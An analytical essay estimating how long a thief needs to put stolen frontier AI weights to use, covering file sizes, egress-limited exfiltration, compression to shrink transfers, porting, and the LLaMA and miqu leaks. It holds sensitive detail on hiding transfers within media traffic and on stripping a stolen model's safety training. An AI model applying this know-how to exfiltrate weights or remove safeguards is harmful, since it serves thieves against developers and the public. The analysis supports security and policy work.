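# How long it takes to turn stolen frontier AI weights into a working capability

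## The stolen file, the steps that follow and how the delay is counted

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the billions of adjustable values that hold a model's knowledge. Together with the right code, they make up the trained model. Some models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so customers send questions and get answers without receiving the weights file.

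Private weights are worth stealing because the thief avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part. In its study of how to secure weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers that the weights fill, to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the file. RAND judged unrestricted abuse of a stolen model to be "eminently feasible".

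A thief who has the file still has to get the model running well enough for its intended use. Some analysts expect this to take days and others many months, and they disagree about which part of the work is slow.

### How big the file is

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices stored mostly in the data centres where developers train and run their models, though some laboratories at the time still kept copies on researchers' laptops. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they work on it, and a thief takes one or more of these.

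The size of the file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes (TB) if each parameter is stored in 2 bytes, 5 TB at 1 byte each, and 2.5 TB at half a byte. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it may reduce the model's quality. Quantised files are slightly larger than these figures because they also hold scaling factors. For example, if every block of 32 half-byte weights shares a one-byte scaling factor, the 2.5 TB file grows to about 2.66 TB.

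The figure of 5 trillion is illustrative, since the leading closed developers do not publish parameter counts. In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. A firmer figure is available for Kimi K3, a current open model whose weights total 1.5 TB, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. You can't work out the parameter count from file size alone, because a 1.5 TB file could hold 750 billion parameters at 2 bytes each or 3 trillion at half a byte each.

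Developers who want to resume training later save the optimiser state along with the weights. The optimiser state contains the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide its next adjustment, and it can be several times larger than the weights. Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need it.

To produce text from the file, a computer turns the prompt into numbers, multiplies them through the weight matrices layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It picks a token and repeats the process for the next. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, are chips built to do this multiplication quickly. A single accelerator has at most a few hundred gigabytes of fast memory, so a 10 TB model has to be spread over dozens of them to run. The inference stack is the software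 that loads the weights, divides them among the chips, coordinates their work and returns the output. A developer's stack is built for its own chips and model architecture, and a thief who takes only the weights does not get it.

### Five steps, and why their durations do not add up

The work between the theft and a useful system falls into five steps.

1. Exfiltration is moving the file from the developer's systems to the thief's. Its length depends on the size of the file and on how much data can leave the data centre in a given time, which developers can restrict with an egress limit.
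2. Integrity validation is checking that the copy is complete, uncorrupted and really the intended model. A cryptographic signature can settle whether a file matches the one its developer published. Tests of behaviour cannot, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), because they only reveal how a file behaves.
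3. Porting is making the model run correctly on chips or software that nobody prepared it for. A thief with the same kind of accelerator as the developer has less of this to do than one with a different kind.
4. Safety and reliability tuning is the further training and testing that the new owner wants before trusting the model with real work. It can also run in the other direction: Thiergart pointed out that a thief can strip out the safety training that the developer put in.
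5. Serving at scale is running enough copies for the intended number of users or tasks, which means finding the accelerators, the power and the people to keep them going.

Some steps can run side by side and some can begin before the theft, so adding up the time each step takes overstates the delay. The table below illustrates this with made-up durations, counting the day the copying starts as day 0. In the first case, the thief has prepared nothing. In the second, the thief has already assembled the accelerators and done three quarters of the porting work by practising on an open-weight model of similar design.

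| Step | Days of work | Nothing prepared | Prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | 10 | day 0 to 10 | day 0 to 10 |
| Integrity validation | 2 | day 9 to 11 | day 9 to 11 |
| Porting | 20 | day 0 to 20 | day 11 to 16 |
| Safety and reliability tuning | 14 | day 20 to 34 | day 16 to 30 |
| Assembling capacity to serve at scale | 60 | day 0 to 60 | finished before day 0 |
| Tuned model running at scale | 106 if simply added | day 60 | day 30 |

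Three assumptions drive the schedule. Half of the checking can happen while the last pieces of the file arrive. The first 15 days of porting need no stolen file, while the last 5 need a complete and checked one. Tuning needs a model that runs. With those in place, the total delay is the longer of two chains:

- the time still needed to assemble capacity, or
- the time until both the checked file and the general porting work are ready, plus the last 5 days of porting, plus tuning.

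The delay is the length of the longest chain of steps that cannot overlap, which project planners call the critical path. For the unprepared thief, the first chain takes 60 days and the second takes 15 + 5 + 14 = 34, so the delay is 60 days. The prepared thief has no steps left in the first chain, and the second takes 11 + 5 + 14 = 30, so the delay is 30 days.

If the developer doubles the copying time from 10 days to 20, the prepared thief finishes on day 40 instead of day 30. The unprepared thief still finishes on day 60, because copying wasn't what held up that operation. Slowing a step delays the thief only if that step is the limiting one, which may not be the one that takes longest. The limiting step depends on what the thief did in advance and on whether this is the thief's first copy, since much of the preparation carries over to later copies.

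### What counts as "in use"

An estimate of the delay also needs an end point, and people who make these estimates often don't state theirs. It is useful to distinguish four possible end points.

The earliest milestone is the first correct output from the model on the thief's machines. Next is use by one specialist team, perhaps a few dozen people in an intelligence service who want the model for a narrow job. A fleet of research agents is a much heavier use, with thousands of copies working in parallel on long tasks. Each copy needs a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a model act as an agent. A harness is a substantial piece of software, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs to about 500,000 lines. Outsiders learned this when the company leaked the source through a packaging error, an incident included in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*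 (2026). The last milestone is a mass public service, open to millions of people and reliable enough that they keep using it.

The two uses differ greatly in computing cost. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model of that time cost under $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, a team that uses 10 million tokens a day would pay at most $50 a day, and a service that produces a trillion would pay up to $5 million a day. The rate is old, and a thief without a large developer's efficiency would probably pay more, but no plausible correction would close the 100,000-fold gap between the two uses.

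A thief does not always want the largest use. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty list of motives, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI on price. He makes an exception for a model that was not previously available to the public and that offers the best performance for its price. If he is right, an estimate that ends with a mass public service measures something that many state thieves would never attempt. An intelligence service may care only about the specialist team. A rival laboratory that wants to speed up its own research needs the fleet of agents, so its delay again depends partly on the supply of accelerators.

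Much of the disagreement over delay comes from counting to different endpoints. In the table's unprepared case, the first correct output arrives on day 20, a specialist team with a modest cluster has a tuned model on day 34, and large-scale use begins on day 60. Estimates of "three weeks" and "two months" could therefore describe the same schedule. RAND's "eminently feasible" fits the early endpoints, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast about the late ones, which RAND did not date.

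### Behind whom, and since when

There is a similar ambiguity at the start. A developer uses a new model internally before selling it, sometimes for months, so a thief's lag can be counted from the first internal use or from the public release. The two are linked:

lag behind internal use = lag behind public release + time between internal use and release

Suppose a developer starts using a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 May. A thief copies it on 11 March and needs 30 days to get it working. On 10 April, the thief is 40 days behind the developer and 21 days ahead of the paying public. If the thief instead copied the file on release day, the same 30 days of work would end on 31 May, 30 days behind the public and 91 days behind the developer.

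Events in 2026 widened the gap between the two clocks. In April Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to 40 large technology firms so that they could repair security holes before attackers found them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models for voluntary government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. It also reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. A laboratory in Beijing would have no legitimate access to a model released on those terms. Holding a model back from legitimate customers does not delay a thief who already has the file, and it makes the stolen copy more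 valuable.

The best starting date for measuring the delay depends on the concern. If a hostile group might gain a dangerous capability before defenders have had time to prepare, the natural starting point is the date defenders got access. The date the developer began using the model internally is better for assessing whether a rival will keep pace in AI research, because the developer's own research starts to benefit then.

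A theft gains a Chinese developer time only if the stolen model is working before the developer's own models would have caught up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. Outsiders can mostly test only what companies release, so this is probably the gap between public models, and the gap to what American laboratories use internally would be longer. With a gap of roughly 200 days, a delay of 30 or 60 days leaves a large gain, while a delay of six months would leave almost none from a single theft. The same source gives the United States about 16 times China's AI computing power, so the gain looks larger when the delay is counted to an early endpoint than to a late one.

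### What the public knows about stolen weights

Very little of this is based on observed thefts. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper's Reuters story, which circulated in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, noted that few malicious thefts of weights are publicly known. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

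In April, before Khanna's letters, a group of senators sent identical letters to nine companies, with answers due on 20 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that one question was how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights. Senator Banks's office (2026) listed two others that bear more closely on the record, asking whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government when they detected a threat. If the companies published full answers to either set of letters, that would improve the evidence more than another round of scenarios would.

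In 2024, RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably. The press reports it cited concern leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak shows how a state service would go about using a model it had secretly stolen.

There were more incidents in 2026, but neither the companies nor the press have reported that weights were stolen in any of them. In May, hackers stole files from Mistral, the French developer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes 450 repositories, offered for around $25,000, with about 5 gigabytes of source code for training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and delivering models. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry whose summary an AI system wrote, lists training data as stolen too. TechRadar's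 version is easier to believe if 5 gigabytes was most of what the hackers took, since RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB. The 10 TB weights file in the example above is also 2,000 times larger than those 5 gigabytes. Code and ideas are much easier to exfiltrate than weights. Thiergart made the same point about algorithmic secrets, which may be only a couple of lines of code.

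Davies (2026), in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*, wrote that hackers had gained access to the model. Daily Sabah explained that the small group got in through a system Anthropic reserves for outside vendors, which let them use Mythos while it ran on someone else's machines. The case looks less serious than the headlines suggest because Anthropic could cut off that access, which a developer cannot do once a copy of the weights has been stolen.

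Federal agents arrested an engineer in October over a recording device in an OpenAI conference room. Prosecutors charged him under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets, a distinction his lawyer stressed in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. OpenAI has said it has no indication that he got illicit access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report. The summary also says outsiders got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages in under 12 hours. Such messages could help a thief understand a stolen model but could not replace the model itself.

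The thin public record of thefts is weak evidence that they are rare, because a victim may never notice a careful theft, and one that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A security consultant told Mint that catching one person means half a dozen more are out there, but this is a guess from someone whose firm sells threat assessments. Accounts from inside the companies give better grounds for doubt. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with the matter described controls so loose that outsiders could learn about OpenAI's technology with relative ease. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security, and one of NDTV's sources said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. By late November the laboratories were recruiting from American intelligence agencies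 to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The public record also provides no evidence about how quickly a thief could put a stolen model to work.

Estimates of the delay have to rely on indirect evidence, and each kind has a predictable bias. Leaked weights show how fast outsiders can get an unfamiliar model running, but the leaks so far involved models much smaller than today's largest. Open releases show how soon a new model runs on a given chip, but the developer has usually published the architecture and often helped the chip maker in advance, so a thief would probably take longer. Calculations from file sizes, transfer rates and chip counts give exact physical limits but leave out mistakes, secrecy and bad luck. Scenarios include these factors but depend on their writers' judgement.

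## The view that a stolen model can be in use within days

People who expect a thief to need only days point out that nearly all the work of making a model comes before the weights exist. RAND described the weights as the "culmination" of several hard-to-get inputs. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one accelerator running for a year), and OpenAI also needed training data and improved algorithms. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the weights without copying them.

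### The argument from cost

In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, said a thief would need some understanding of machine learning as well as the computing power and architecture on RAND's list. But he called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. He estimated that stealing them saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once you count the staff and infrastructure that training-cost figures leave out. The thief also escapes the developer's controls, since nobody monitors what the thief asks the model to do.

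By RAND's figures, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for running a model to produce 15.6 trillion tokens. The specialist team in the earlier example would take more than 4,000 years to use that many, and the mass service would take 16 days.

Nevo's argument is about cost and control, and he doesn't say how many days the work would take. A task can be cheap compared with a training run and still take months, if engineers have to find faults one after another and extra money doesn't speed up the search. He did say the thief might gain "years of advantage" over where they would otherwise have been. That could be true of a state with no frontier developer of its own, but it seems unlikely for a Chinese laboratory that is only months behind.

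His main concern, ahead of the race between countries, was that somebody would use a dangerous model to do something terrible. If that happened, it would hardly matter that the developer had a better model a few months later. This concern fits the early endpoints.

To show that a stolen model can be put to use within days, as well as cheaply, we need cases in which outsiders suddenly had a capable model's weights and someone recorded what they did next. Two such leaks are well documented.

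### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. A week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, quoting Vice, called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

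A leaked internal memo by a Google researcher gives a timeline of what followed. Patel and Ahmad (2023) verified the memo and published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, although they disagreed with its argument that Google and OpenAI had no lasting advantage over open-source developers. Some of the memo's dates are wrong. It dates the first practical laptop version to 18 March, but Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running one on the night of 10 March and published his account the next day. The memo also dates Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, to 19 March, but links to an announcement from 30 March. The table uses the corrected dates.

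| Date in 2023 | Days after leak | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0 | The weights appear on 4chan |
| By 6 March | 3 | Users have the model running with Meta's code, and one of them fixes its poor default settings |
| 10 March | 7 | Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, releases llama.cpp, which runs smaller LLaMA models on a laptop |
| 12 March | 9 | The 7-billion version runs on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, at 10 seconds per token |
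| 13 March | 10 | Stanford releases Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions |
| 30 March | 27 | A group from several universities announces Vicuna, trained for about $300 |
| 15 April | 43 | The Open Assistant project releases a chat model that people prefer to ChatGPT 48.3% of the time |

The first three days are the most relevant to a thief. A researcher who goes by shawwn (2023) described them in an interview with The Verge and later posted the transcript. Downloading the files from other users would have taken over 16 hours, but a direct link to Meta's servers cut that to about half an hour. Producing text then required very little expertise, because Meta had already published code that did it.

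Producing good text was harder. For several days, the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was a bad model. According to shawwn, the weights were fine and Meta's default settings were at fault. The temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are picked, was too high, and nothing discouraged the model from repeating itself. With those settings changed, the output seemed close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, though this was one user's impression after a couple of hours of Star Trek questions, not the result of a formal test. Still, it shows that a model can run correctly and produce poor text, and a thief might waste days wondering whether the copy was corrupt.

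Adapting LLaMA went much faster than expected. On 6 March, shawwn guessed that it would take about a year, and two at most, for somebody to work out how to give the model the kind of training that turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Stanford released Alpaca a week later, and a companion project reproduced its training within hours on a single consumer graphics card. Open Assistant's model came 40 days after the forecast. Having people compare chat answers is a fairly weak test, because a model can be pleasant to talk to without being much use to a weapons engineer or a hacker. Still, a knowledgeable person's forecast was far too long, and anyone who estimates many months for similar work should have a reason to think their estimate won't be too long as well.

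Nevo said that people also learned from the leak that trained-in guardrails, such as refusing dangerous requests, can be removed. That lesson must have come from later models, because the leaked LLaMA had no conversation training and so had no such guardrails.

### "miqu", January 2024

The second leak shows how much sooner a leaked model can be used when the software to run it already exists. On or about 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The upload contained three versions of one 70-billion-parameter model. The page for miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* lists them at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, quantised to roughly 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. All three were saved in the format that llama.cpp uses, so anyone with enough memory could download one and run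 it without porting it.

The uploader, miqudev, also gave the prompt format on the model's information page, warned users not to change the settings that help the model keep track of word order, and listed the sampling settings used in testing. These brief instructions spared users the confusion that LLaMA's defaults had caused.

Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) records that on 30 January another user published a 16-bit version in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models. The conversion made the model easier to work with but couldn't restore the precision lost in quantisation. Users were already testing the model, and The Decoder reported that in most of these early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly released model. In a post of 31 January, reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that miqu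 was an old Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer. Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

Outsiders had run miqu, converted it and compared it with its rivals within three days, before anybody had confirmed what it was. It leaked as 4-bit files and was already trained to answer questions, whereas LLaMA users got 4-bit files after a week and that training after ten days. Much of the difference comes from miqu sharing its design with Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, because programmers had spent ten months improving software for that family of models. This is a small public example of a repeat-copy delay being shorter than a first-copy delay. The comparison makes miqu's delay look a little shorter than it was, because somebody had quantised the model before the leak and nobody outside knows how long that took.

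Nevo himself didn't regard either leak as a major security event. Meta was giving LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway. Mistral had shared its model quite freely with customers, and Mensch responded to the upload by suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The people who used these models didn't need to hide and could ask one another for help.

### Open models on release day

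Both leaked models are very small by current standards. According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026), V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two new models, has 1.6 trillion parameters. That is about 25 times as many as the largest LLaMA and 23 times as many as miqu. The illustrative 5-trillion-parameter model is about three times the size of V4-Pro.

The growth has raised memory requirements more than computation per token. V4-Pro is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It activates 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 65 billion for the largest LLaMA, so the amount of arithmetic is roughly comparable. But all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's parameters have to be in memory. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 800 gigabytes, so several accelerators have to work together on every answer. A hobbyist's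 laptop can't hold that much, which makes the speed of hobbyists in 2023 weak evidence about models of this size.

Open-weight releases are better evidence, because developers now publish very large models and outsiders can often run them the same day. Two releases, one from 2025 and one from 2026, show what outsiders need to run a model that quickly.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, the larger with about 120 billion parameters. The same day, vLLM (2025) announced that its free software for running models supported them on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators and some AMD chips. Users needed a special build of vLLM and a test version of PyTorch because the ordinary versions weren't ready. The work had started before the release. Nvidia wrote that its engineers "partnered closely with OpenAI" to make the models fast from the first day. The company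 also worked with the vLLM team to check the accuracy of the output. It used specially written kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's heaviest calculations on the chip. OpenAI contributed a guide, *How to run gpt-oss with vLLM*, which explains how to let the model use outside tools.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that SGLang, another free inference stack, could serve the model on launch day. A companion system called Miles could already train it further using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for good answers. V4 had a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, and it stored some of its weights in a 4-bit format. The SGLang and Miles engineers had built software specifically for both. Designing, writing and testing that software takes more than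 an afternoon, so they almost certainly knew V4's design before the public did.

Support on release day was also far from finished. vLLM described its V4 support as an initial release, with more optimisation under way. PyTorch called SGLang's first version "only the starting point". In April, that version processed about 2,200 tokens per second on each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system. By June, new software had raised that to about 11,200, and the engineers had fixed bugs that made the service unstable. The gain for gpt-oss was smaller. vLLM's *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell* reported 38% more maximum throughput after further tuning.

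A fivefold gain in speed matters mainly to users who process very large numbers of tokens. Handling a trillion tokens a day would keep about 5,300 GPUs fully busy at the April rate, but only about 1,000 at the June rate. A specialist team using 10 million tokens a day would barely notice the difference, because even at the April rate it would need little more than one GPU-hour of processing a day. The team would still need enough GPUs to hold the model.

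### How much of this carries over to a theft

A model can run on "day 0" only if somebody has done the work beforehand, so a thief's delay depends on how much of that work is possible before the theft. The engineers who did it for gpt-oss and V4 had the architecture and the settings, which a thief may lack. The leaked models were also easier to get running than they look, because LLaMA users had Meta's code, and miqu users had a familiar design and a note on how to run it.

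This objection is weaker if the thief learned the architecture months before stealing the weights, because they could then write and test the software in advance, much as Nvidia's engineers did for gpt-oss. RAND pointed out that an architecture contains much less information than the weights, little enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more employees need to know it. Release-day speed is therefore possible, but only for a thief who has been collecting information for some time. An opportunist who comes across the weights of an unfamiliar model has only the file to start from.

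It is also unclear how a secret team would compare with an open crowd. Thousands of people may have tried LLaMA in its first days, and each could use what the others had found. The record also favours success, because people report getting a model to run on their phone more often than they report failing. A state laboratory has fewer people and can't ask for help on a public forum, but its engineers are full-time professionals with proper hardware, and they can practise on open models for as long as they like. I expect such a team to match the hobbyists' progress in the first week if the stolen model's design is close to a published one. The leaks and open releases don't provide much guidance for a truly new design.

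The evidence supports this view for the two early endpoints. A competent team with a complete file, suitable Nvidia accelerators and a model design it has prepared for could plausibly get correct output within days and put the model to specialist use soon afterwards. A finished commercial model would already follow instructions, so the team could skip the step that took LLaMA users ten days. The five days of final porting in the earlier illustrative schedule are about right for this case, but too few for a team moving the model to Chinese chips. Even companies with published instructions sometimes deploy open models with faults that lower their quality.

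The view is harder to support for the two later endpoints. Neither leak involved thousands of agents doing long research tasks, and the models of the time couldn't have done them. Nevo mentioned that within a month of GPT-4's launch, somebody built an agent on it called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, but it made little progress. The episode suggests that a crude harness takes weeks at most, though its builder was using a model that OpenAI was already running. The closest comparison for a mass public service is the months of speed and stability work on V4, and the engineers doing that work had the developer's published design and plenty of outside help.

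All of these cases also begin with a file that anyone could download. At 220 megabytes per second, the speed shawwn got from Meta's servers, a 10 TB model would take under 13 hours to download. A thief copying the model out of a guarded data centre could not count on anything like that speed.

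## The view that copying the file out takes longest

Other analysts expect the thief to spend most of the delay waiting for the file. The basic relation is simple:

transfer time = compressed file size ÷ usable outbound rate

A thief usually has to copy the file out far more slowly than a data centre's cables allow, because using too much of the capacity is likely to attract attention. A 10 TB file that would take 13 hours at the speed of the LLaMA download takes 116 days at 1 MB per second. Developers don't generally publish their outbound rates, so the estimates below depend heavily on assumptions.

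### Open and closed connections in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, Chinese intelligence steals a model called Agent-2 from an invented American developer, OpenBrain, in February 2027. The file is about 2.5 TB, and the data centre's connections can carry around 100 GB per second in total. Each 100 GB piece of the file leaves in under five minutes, and the whole active operation takes less than two hours.

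That is an average of at least 350 MB per second. At full capacity, the connections could carry the file in 25 seconds, so its size does little to protect it from theft.

The scenario describes the 2.5 TB file as 5 trillion half-precision parameters, but half precision normally uses 2 bytes per parameter, which would make the file 10 TB. Copying 10 TB at the same average rate would take eight hours, so the theft would still fit within a working day.

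OpenBrain then closes many of its fast outside connections. Its next model, Agent-3, is about 10 TB, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a similar theft would now need more than three months. It doesn't give the rate behind this estimate, but the rate is easy to derive:

10 TB ÷ 90 days = 10,000,000 MB ÷ 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 MB per second

This is at most about 111 GB a day, or 1.3 MB per second, because the theft takes over three months. The file is four times the size of Agent-2's, but the connection is about 270 times slower, so nearly all of the extra time comes from closing connections. At this speed, even Agent-2's 2.5 TB file would take about 22 days.

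The AI Futures Project calls the change "a relatively quick fix" that slows OpenBrain's research only a little. But OpenBrain has to keep fast links open between data centres that train a model together, because they need to exchange weights quickly, so it adds monitoring and encryption to those links. The three-month figure therefore applies only to a thief who is limited to the slow connections.

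*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, includes transfer time in its definition of good security. It adapts RAND's five security levels, which range from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer reaches a given level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of preventing that class of attacker from stealing its frontier model in under two months. Copying out a 10 TB file in two months requires an average of 1.9 MB per second. The rate implied for Agent-3 is lower, so OpenBrain meets this standard.

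Under this definition, a developer can lose security by making its models smaller. A 2.5 TB model would need a limit of about 0.5 MB per second for copying to take the same two months. Dean recognised that the required rate depends on file size, and he expected frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as automated research made them more efficient.

He also compared stealing weights, at 2 TB a month, with stealing algorithmic secrets, at 1 KB a month. He described the difference as about a million-fold, but it is two billion-fold, which makes his point stronger. Egress limits can protect only very large files, so they do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets.

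### How far compression could shorten the transfer

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that a thief could shrink the file far more than developers normally do. A thief only needs a file that can be turned back into a good model later, even if that takes a lot of extra training, whereas a developer needs the compressed model itself to run quickly and well.

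One estimate of transfer times uses a model of roughly GPT-4's rumoured size, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 3.6 TB. It assumes that a public AI service has 100 million daily users and that the thief can use at most 0.02% of the data the service sends them. How much the thief can send therefore depends on what customers receive, since text takes up very little space, while images, sound and video take up much more.

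The table gives the results of their formula, with and without their assumed 32-fold compression.

| What the average customer receives each day | Thief's daily allowance | Full 3.6 TB file | After 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 30.6 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
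| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23.1 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output affects the transfer time more than compression does. Adding one image a day for each customer shortens the transfer 51-fold, compared with 32-fold for compressing the file. Brown and colleagues describe the video case as hypothetical. They also point out that a developer could keep the language model's servers physically separate from those that send out images, sound and video. A thief who had reached only the language model would then face the transfer time in the top row of the table.

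A slow transfer also gives the developer more time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day and counted the theft as a failure if the developer detected it before the copy was complete. Under these assumptions, the thief has a 0.25% chance of completing the 6,000-day transfer and an 83% chance of completing the 188-day one. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the thief's chance of completing the 188-day transfer falls to 15%.

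The 0.1% is a guess, which the paper calls "highly situational". The paper uses the same figure however much the thief sends, which can't be right for the larger allowances. It also omits the computation needed to compress the file, which would have to happen on the developer's own machines before the data left.

### Whether the compressed model still works

Brown and colleagues tried 32-fold compression on two small open models from the Qwen2 family, neither of them close to a frontier model. These models normally use 16 bits per parameter. After compressing the weights, they trained each model further to repair the damage and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

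| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold compression. The larger model lost 9.3 points at half that compression, and at 1.5 bits per parameter it scored lower than the uncompressed smaller model.

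The 1.5-billion-parameter model had 1 billion tokens of repair training, while the 7-billion-parameter model had only 50 million. These results therefore don't show how much of the larger model's loss came from its size and how much from its shorter training, so they aren't enough to conclude that larger models compress badly.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. Their evidence includes Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that they compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, with very little error. But they measured this error only as the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. They lacked the resources to run the compressed model on any tests.

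A small average error can be misleading, because larger networks tend to have smaller individual weights. Replacing a tiny weight with zero produces a tiny error, even if that weight mattered. Until somebody repairs a compressed 70-billion-parameter model and tests it, the 160-fold figure isn't a reliable basis for estimating how long a theft would take.

The small model kept most of its MMLU score when compressed about 14-fold, and the larger one when compressed about 5-fold. At those levels, the transfer would take 8 to 22 days instead of 3.7 in the text-and-image case, and between 14 months and three years with text alone.

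MMLU is also an undemanding test for this purpose. A model could keep its general knowledge but lose the ability to carry out a research task over many hours, where small errors build up. Brown and colleagues repaired their models with ordinary text and examples of instructions, but a frontier model has also been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and a thief might not have the material to restore what that added.

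### Repair training takes time too

Heavy compression shortens the transfer, but the thief then has to spend time repairing the model in their data centre. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. The AI Futures Project assumes that an Nvidia H100 accelerator performs about 400 trillion useful calculations per second. These two numbers can be used to estimate how long 1,000 H100s would need to repair a 1.8-trillion-parameter model.

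If 1 billion tokens were enough, as they nearly were for the small Qwen2 model, repair would take under eight hours. If the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to the model, repair would need 1.2 trillion and take about a year. Ten thousand H100s would cut that to 37 days. A mixture-of-experts model would take less time to repair.

The truth is probably between these extremes, but no experiment on a large model has narrowed the range. In the text-and-image case, 32-fold compression saves 114 days of copying, so it speeds up the theft only if repair takes less than that. Repair can't overlap much with copying, because the thief needs nearly the whole file before the model can run.

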